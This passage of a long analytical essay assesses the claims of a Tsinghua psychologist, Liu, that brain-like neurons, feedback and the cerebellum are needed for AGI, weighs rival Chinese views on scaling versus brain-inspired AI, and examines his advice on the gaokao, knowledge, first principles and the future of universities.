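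This figure comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of one cell from a rat's cortex would respond to its inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

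The study measured how hard a neuron is to imitate, not how much useful work it does. A network might need many layers to predict the path of a falling leaf, even though the leaf is not solving a problem. The result also shows that enough simple units can do what a complex one does. Liu's objection is therefore about efficiency, and does not show that a network of simple units could never reach AGI.

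Better evidence that complex neurons do something useful came in October 2026. A Chinese Academy of Sciences team trained mice to work out a hidden rule about sounds, then changed the rule without warning. China Central Television's website (2026) reported that the outermost dendrites of cells in the auditory cortex carried the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell bodies received the sounds. A single cell could compare the two, which may let a mouse adapt before its brain has changed any connections. Artificial networks usually need far more examples than animals do, so engineers might want to copy this mechanism.

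Liu said that about 40% of the brain's connections are long-distance feedback connections, for instance from the frontal lobe to the visual cortex, and that they help the brain form hypotheses and resolve uncertainty. That figure is far too high as a share of all connections. Nikola Markov and colleagues (2011) traced the inputs to eight areas of the macaque cortex and found that about 80% of the cells sending them were in the same area and only 3% were at long range. The 40% may refer to a narrower group of connections.

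Feedback does matter, though. Kohitij Kar and colleagues (2019) tested monkeys on pictures of objects that networks without feedback failed to recognise. The monkeys could recognise the objects, but the signals identifying them appeared in the visual cortex about 30 milliseconds later than for easy pictures, as expected if the brain were processing the image again. Deeper networks predicted these late signals better, which suggests that extra layers can partly substitute for feedback.

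A language model also has a kind of feedback, which Liu's description leaves out. Signals pass through the Transformer from the first layer to the last to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the whole network again, so the model can write down a guess, check it and correct it. Liu is right that this channel is narrow, since the last layers can influence the first ones only through the tokens the model produces.

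He went further and said that the lack of feedback limits reasoning. This resembles LeCun's complaint about a fixed number of computing steps, and the answer is again that a model can write out its reasoning. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how much this can help. If a Transformer can write intermediate steps before it answers, and the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows what a Transformer could do with suitable weights, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

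Liu's claim about parallel processing confuses how a Transformer reads with how it writes. He said that it works through one token after another, whereas a person who sees a flying object simply dodges. A Transformer does write its output one token at a time, but it reads its input in parallel, which is largely why it became popular. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a translated interview from 2026, Huang uses the long novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* as an example. Older networks read from beginning to end, whereas a Transformer can compute the relation between any two characters anywhere in the book. Vision models do the same with the patches of an image.

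In a large model, only the output comes one token at a time, but that can make the model too slow for a robot that has to react quickly. A machine can react quickly without a brain-like design, however. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, an autonomous racing drone controlled by a small conventional network, had beaten three human champions.

### The cerebellum and robots

Liu thinks the largest gap is in movement. According to the listener's summary, he said that the cerebellum has about 70 billion neurons, six or seven times as many as the cerebral cortex, and that it holds an intuitive model of the physical world, which lets us grip a full cup harder than an empty one without thinking. He called this "System 1", the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking, and said that AI has so far dealt only with the slow, deliberate "System 2".

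The first number is right, but the ratio is too high. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted about 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex, a ratio of a little over four to one. The idea of a physical model in the cerebellum has good support. For example, people with damage there often misjudge how hard to grip things.

But the cerebellum is an awkward example for Liu, who criticises Transformers for using simple units. Its output cells are very elaborate, but almost all its neurons are tiny, simple granule cells, which typically receive only about four inputs each. Automatic thinking also happens outside the cerebellum. Face recognition, which Liu has studied, is instant and effortless but relies largely on the cortex, and artificial networks have been good at it for years.

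He also said that existing robots, including Tesla's humanoid Optimus, have no real eyes and are pre-programmed industrial arms in a different shape. That was too harsh even in 2025. In April that year, the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots using cameras and a learned model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though it said the model still often made mistakes. Huang told his interviewer that a version of BAAI's model Emu3 did as well as specialised robot models on CALVIN, a test in which a robot arm has to carry out a series of instructions. However, CALVIN takes place in a simulation, where objects are slippery or heavier than expected only if the programmers make them so.

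Liu's emphasis on the physical world therefore holds up better than his explanation for the gap. Robots have far less data to learn from than language models, which can be trained on much of the internet, and a robot's mistakes can break things. These problems would slow progress whatever the network's design.

### Huang, Zhang and Zhu

Huang chairs the institute where Liu is a chief scientist, and he believes the path to AGI has already been found. He gave the Geopolitechs interview after *Nature* published the Emu3 paper in February 2026. Emu3 learns from text, images and video in the same way, by predicting the next token, and Huang said this method can handle any kind of data. He said that only language data is running out, and that measurements from scientific experiments could keep larger models improving.

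Huang and Liu both appeal to evolution but draw opposite conclusions. Liu thinks evolution has already found the right design and we should copy it. Huang sees training as a kind of evolution, in which the Transformer supplies the basic structure and the data supply the pressure. He argues that intelligence can therefore develop without anyone understanding the brain, which he calls a "dark forest".

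Liu and Huang also disagree about the aeroplane analogy. Liu recalled that Hinton's early critics thought anyone who wanted to fly should study aerodynamics, not feathers, and the profile credits Hinton and others with proving that imitating the brain was the only right way. Huang pointed out that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamic theory was mature. Hinton's career supports Liu's argument less than Liu suggests. Artificial neural networks copy the brain only in part. They are trained by backpropagation, and nobody has shown that the brain learns that way. In 2023 Hinton said that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's own.

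The recent results in mathematics favour Huang, but he also overstates his case. He calls next-token prediction the only universal route, but one success cannot rule out others. When he says that AGI already exists to some extent, he means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower standard than doing everything people can do. BAAI is pursuing several routes. At its conference in June 2026, it presented the newer Emu3.5 alongside a neuroscience model and a "brain" for robots, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026).

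Zhang Xu, who heads the Chinese Neuroscience Society, holds a view closer to Liu's. In 科技日报's *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (2026), Zhang says mainstream AI has reached a bottleneck because it needs so many chips and so much data. He says the human brain runs on 20 watts, while an AI system of the same scale uses 8 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. He expects brain-inspired personal computers in ordinary homes within five years. He is helping to set up companies in this field, so he has an interest in its success.

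The energy comparison exaggerates the difference, because a large AI installation can serve many people at once. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in 43 seconds. Training and long chains of reasoning use much more energy, so efficiency is still a good reason to study the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), from an American workshop of about seventy people, likewise finds deep mismatches between current AI and biological intelligence.

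A team led by Li Guoqi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built large brain-inspired models. Zhao Guangli (2026), in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, describes how the team gave the basic units richer behaviour over time and trained models of up to 76 billion parameters on 512 Chinese-made chips. The models process very long texts many times more efficiently than conventional ones. *SpikingBrain* (2025), the team's technical report on the first version, describes converting an existing Transformer and training it further. Brain-inspired AI may therefore improve the Transformer rather than replace it.

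Zhu Songchun of Peking University also rejects the idea that bigger models are enough, but not because they are unlike the brain. According to Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), he wants AI that can do an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and act on its own values, all from small amounts of data. He compares today's language models to parrots and AGI to a crow in VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’*, and has written elsewhere about crows that, without being taught, drop nuts on a road so that cars will crack them. He also considers the choice of approach a matter of national independence, and says that American talk of data and chips discourages other countries from trying anything else.

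Zhu had stayed away from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai since 2019, and 晓静 (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, treats his absence as a comment on the conference's enthusiasm for large models. He returned in July 2026, still critical. Zhu and Liu are both doubtful about scale, but Zhu's tests concern what a system can do and why it acts, so a machine without realistic neurons could pass them and even a perfect digital mouse would probably fail.

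## Advice on education, and his reach in Chinese public discussion

Liu doubts that large language models will lead to AGI, but he thinks they have already made much of schooling pointless. In September 2023 he said that knowledge was becoming unimportant because anyone could look it up. On a podcast that is probably more recent, he called education that focuses on memorising knowledge "completely worthless", according to a listener's summary. In the headline of its August 2026 profile, China Newsweek attributed to him the prediction that universities will either die off or go through a revolution.

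### The college entrance exam

About 12.9 million people registered in 2023 for the gaokao, the national exam that largely decides who goes to which Chinese university. Liu told Niu and Wang that it mainly tests knowledge pupils have already learned. He expected GPT to force a reform, after which the exam would be used to predict what a child will be able to do and which subject would suit them. Schools would train innovators instead of "knowledge-type workers". He thought nobody could stop this change, which he compared to trains and cars replacing horse-drawn carriages.

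He also expected AI to improve teaching. He said online courses had made teaching more efficient without changing its nature, whereas GPT could adapt to each pupil and argue with them. He hoped this would develop critical thinking, curiosity and "self-drive", the will to learn without being pushed.

Although the gaokao tests what students have already learned, Chong-En Bai, Wei Chi and Xiaoye Qian (2014) found that its scores predicted students' later grades at two Chinese universities. Liu could reply that good grades are not the same as innovation. But China has already tried selecting students for promise, by letting leading universities admit applicants with special talents on lower gaokao scores from 2003 to 2019. Some families bought research papers and patents for their children to submit, and the Ministry of Education ended the scheme in 2020. A test of knowledge is narrow, but a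 good result is hard to buy. Liu did not tell his interviewers how an exam could measure future creativity and be equally hard to cheat.

### Five abilities, then three

In June 2025 the technology news site 36Kr published an extract from Liu's book on AGI. In it he recommended five abilities: research, statistics, logic, psychology and rhetoric. Students in medieval Europe began with logic and rhetoric, along with grammar. The list is more practical than his earlier advice because teachers already know how to teach all five. But each is partly a body of knowledge, and a student who has never heard of selection bias will not think to ask a chatbot about it.

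A year later, in July 2026, he gave 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) a different list. He said students need critical thinking because AI produces so much false information. He also said they need to be able to create something from nothing, "from 0 to 1", because AI can only combine what exists while people can explore the unknown. Finally, he said they need self-motivation so that they find their own purpose instead of becoming screws on an assembly line.

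The second reason is less convincing now than when Liu gave it. Jiang Yifan (2026), a recent humanities graduate of Tsinghua, spent five and a half months on an article about AI in universities and noted that AI had produced its Navier–Stokes proof before the article was finished. Liu could say that the proof combined existing methods, but most human discoveries do that too, so it is unclear what would count as starting from nothing. Self-drive is a safer recommendation, because people still have to decide which problems are worth solving, and a student who does not care about any of them will get little out of AI's help.

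### Selfhood and AI-native thinking

Liu gave his most radical advice on the podcast, though the only source is again the listener's summary, posted on the blog kingjinsight. According to the summary, he said that the whole school system, from primary school to university, grew out of the first Industrial Revolution and now serves a "false demand". This history is doubtful for China, where candidates for the imperial civil service were memorising the Confucian classics more than a thousand years before there were factories.

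Liu thinks the division of labour in industrial work suppressed people's sense of self. He argues that one person with ten thousand GPUs, the chips that run AI, could now be a whole company, so education should help children discover who they are and what they want. Few people could afford that many chips. Jiang reports that 80 of them cost about 10 million yuan, so ten thousand would cost about 1.25 billion. A one-person company would probably rent AI by the task instead, which is far cheaper.

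Interest is a good reason to learn, but children's interests are still developing. Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger (2006) describe interest as developing in stages. Something first catches a person's attention, and a lasting interest forms as they learn more about it. A child who has never encountered geology cannot find out that they want to study it. This is an argument for a broad curriculum, including subjects that pupils would not have chosen.

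Liu also wants children to become "AI-native", which means treating AI as part of their own body rather than a tool. He thinks this is easier for children because adults have fixed habits of thought. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998) about Otto, an imagined man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does the job of his memory. One of their conditions was that Otto automatically trusts what he reads there, as other people trust what they remember.

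That condition conflicts with Liu's own advice. He told Science and Technology Daily that students must learn to check what AI tells them because it often makes things up. People don't check their own hands this way, so children who use AI fluently but still distrust it are treating it as a very good tool rather than as a part of the body.

### First principles

His third piece of advice on the podcast was that children should reason from first principles and ask, "What is my logical starting point?" before any decision. Liu said that AI can answer any surface-level question but cannot find this starting point, and that creativity begins there.

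In 2023 he had traced the idea to Aristotle and to a line he attributed to Confucius, that a gentleman attends to the root, and that the Way grows from the root once it is firm. The *Analects* attributes the line to a disciple, You Ruo, who was talking about respect for parents and elder brothers. Aristotle's view also fits the idea poorly, because he held that nobody can deduce first principles and that people reach them through perception, memory and long experience.

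Liu's case against the gaokao shows how the method works. He argues that people can look up knowledge whenever they want and that an exam should test only what they need to remember, so the gaokao should not test knowledge. This conclusion depends on a premise Liu left unstated, that people don't need to remember what they can look up. Deduction can't establish that premise, which requires evidence on whether looking something up is as good as knowing it.

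### What knowledge does for reasoning

The evidence is mostly against him. Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie (1988) gave 64 American pupils a written account of part of a baseball game and asked them to act it out with figures and retell it. Weak readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than good readers who knew little. The pupils who knew the game could see which events mattered and how one led to another.

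How well people reason logically also depends on the subject. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) showed students four cards and a rule, and asked which cards they would need to turn over to check whether the rule had been broken. When the rule was about letters and numbers, none of the 40 students chose correctly. When it was about drinking beer under the legal age, 29 did, although the two puzzles have the same logical form. Psychologists disagree about whether this is due to familiarity or a special ability to detect cheating. Either way, the students did not have the general skill of "if … then" reasoning, applicable to any subject, that Liu considers the origin of human creativity.

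But Liu is right that knowledge is not enough. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019) watched ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. Professional-looking logos and addresses often fooled the historians as well as the students. The fact checkers did better because they soon left an unfamiliar site to see what others said about it. Schools can teach this habit, which is close to what Liu means by critical thinking.

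Liu gave one of the better arguments for knowledge in the 2023 interview. He said that a brain without knowledge is not enough, and he defined education as using civilisation and knowledge to train the brain. A few answers later, he said that knowledge was no longer important. But the modern adult he imagined leading people 5,000 years ago would have had no internet connection, and so would have had to rely on what they already knew.

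He may mean only that drilling isolated facts is a waste of time. The educationist Li Yongzhi makes that case more carefully in *AI重新定义教育* ("AI Redefines Education"). According to Hu Ling (2026), a Shanghai headmaster who reviewed the book for China Education Daily, Li wants pupils to build and keep revising a "world model" in their minds instead of collecting fragments. On this view, a fact matters because of its connections to other facts, and pupils can only connect facts they know.

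The publisher Wang Bin drew a similar distinction at a book launch in November 2026. Someone asked whether an AI's proof counts as knowledge if it has passed every check but no human understands it. China Science Daily (2026) reported that Wang said it does, but that knowledge affects people only after they understand it.

A trial in Turkey gives mixed support to Liu's hopes for personal tuition. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students there. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems, but then scored 17% lower than the others in an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

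### Die off or change

The headline about universities is bleak, and many people who work in them are worried. Jiang interviewed more than thirty students, teachers and people in the industry. One doctoral student in AI said the share of people around them who were dropping out had risen from 30% to almost 50%. Another person had produced four acceptable papers in a week. An intern at a large company could use 80 AI chips, compared with eight in a university laboratory. These stories come from a field with unusually high pay, and most departments are not losing half their doctoral students to Silicon Valley.

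Li Luming, the president of Liu's university, Tsinghua, has admitted that many teachers there say they no longer know how to teach. But he rejects the idea that AI will destroy higher education, China Education Daily (2026) reported in June. In programming classes, he wants students to direct the AI as architects and judge its code as examiners. Two other university leaders, Lu Dan and Xi Youmin, agreed in September that companies will never replace universities, although Lu expects some universities to fail. Xi describes five levels of university education, the lowest of which is mastering existing knowledge, the foundation for the rest. 芯位科技 (2026), the education company that Lu heads, published their conversation.

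"Die off or change" is also too simple, because a university does more than one thing. TOP创新区研究院 (2026), discussing a speech by the dean of Harvard College, separates three things that a degree provides: skills, a signal to employers that the holder is able and persistent, and a network of classmates. AI does the most damage to the first, so a university could teach badly and still survive for a long time on its reputation and its alumni. But the signal also weakens when employers suspect that a chatbot wrote the essays.

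Teaching in Liu's own department better illustrates the change he wants. His general course "Mysteries of the Mind" uses phenomenon-based learning, a Finnish approach in which students start with something they can observe and use any subject that helps explain it. Tsinghua University lists brain science, AI, anthropology, sociology and linguistics among the course's subjects. The department has since brought in foreign experts to train all its teachers in the method.

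Liu's department has also created a new undergraduate major in psychology, brain science and cognitive science. Classes normally have no more than 20 students, and Liu describes the work as building the ship while sailing it. The first part of the course is demanding in a traditional way, with students taking mathematics, statistics, programming and at least ten credits of physics before they concentrate on experiments and AI models. These requirements suggest that the department still values knowledge, despite Liu's remarks on podcasts about its worth.

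### Fame and agreement

Liu is famous by the standards of Chinese academics. He has appeared on national television, taught an audio course on Dedao, and been interviewed by Tencent. The headline of a magazine profile called him 顶流 ("top traffic"), slang for celebrities with the biggest online followings. People's Daily Online reprinted the Science and Technology Daily article about his department's new major. This coverage is good evidence that editors think readers want to hear from him, but it does not show how many people read or heard him, or whether they changed their minds.

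Many Chinese educators hold similar opinions. At a forum in Shanghai on 5 December 2026, Ren Shaobo of Zhejiang University said that universities should train people to think and to direct AI at new problems, not to calculate faster than AI. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, said that answering questions is very different from educating people. 文汇报's report on the forum does not mention Liu, and neither does Hu's review of Li Yongzhi's book. Tsinghua's computer science department published a "red book" on AI in general education in September 2026. Its central aim is "cognitive autonomy", according to AI光影社's *清华AIGE红皮书解读（2）* (2026). That sounds much like Liu's emphasis on the self, but worry about people handing their thinking over to machines is common. Also in September, Peking University's president, Gao Song, warned new students that relying on machine answers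 makes the mind lazy, as Science and Technology Daily reported.

The complaint about memorising is also much older than ChatGPT. In 2001 the Ministry of Education's outline for reforming the school curriculum called for less emphasis on transmitting knowledge. In 2004 Wang Cesan, an educationist at Beijing Normal University, attacked what he saw as a trend of looking down on knowledge, and Zhong Qiquan, a leading supporter of the reform, compared Wang's ideas to mouldy cheese. Liu joined Beijing Normal the following year. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for education to move from transmitting knowledge towards developing ability, but this was a long-standing official aim and should not be credited to Liu.

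His larger ideas also have many sources. Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, a bestseller in China since its translation in 2014, popularised the term "cognitive revolution" for a change he dates to about 70,000 years ago, and Harari ends the book by asking whether our species will replace itself. A Chinese writer who uses the phrase may well have taken it from him. Li Deyi counts three cognitive revolutions to Liu's two, which suggests that the term was in general use. Zhang Xiaoyu, who writes about technology and political thought, uses the phrase "civilisation contract" when discussing how people might live with machines far more capable than themselves. He treats this as a question of what terms the two sides could agree, whereas Liu compared people to ants, which are in no position to negotiate.

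The views of Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology are closer to Liu's. In *碳硅纪元* ("The Carbon-Silicon Era"), published in July 2026, Guo treats silicon-based intelligence as a form of life and, like Liu, appeals to emergence. In an interview with Chinese Social Sciences Today (2026), he named Schrödinger, Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as sources. He also disputed the kind of argument Liu makes about the brain, saying that birds flap their wings and planes use jets, but nobody concludes that planes cannot fly.

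### Where his influence is visible

The clearest case of Liu's influence is the new major, which combines psychology, brain science and AI in one degree, as he recommends in public. The Ministry of Education included it in its 2026 catalogue of undergraduate subjects, one of 38 additions that year, and 40 Tsinghua students had chosen the programme by July. As chair, Liu had a large part in creating it, but other people built it too, including his deputy Wu Zhen, who runs undergraduate teaching. The ministry's decision does not show that Liu's talks persuaded officials. The department may also reach schools directly, since Tsinghua University announced its first forum for school principals in March 2026.
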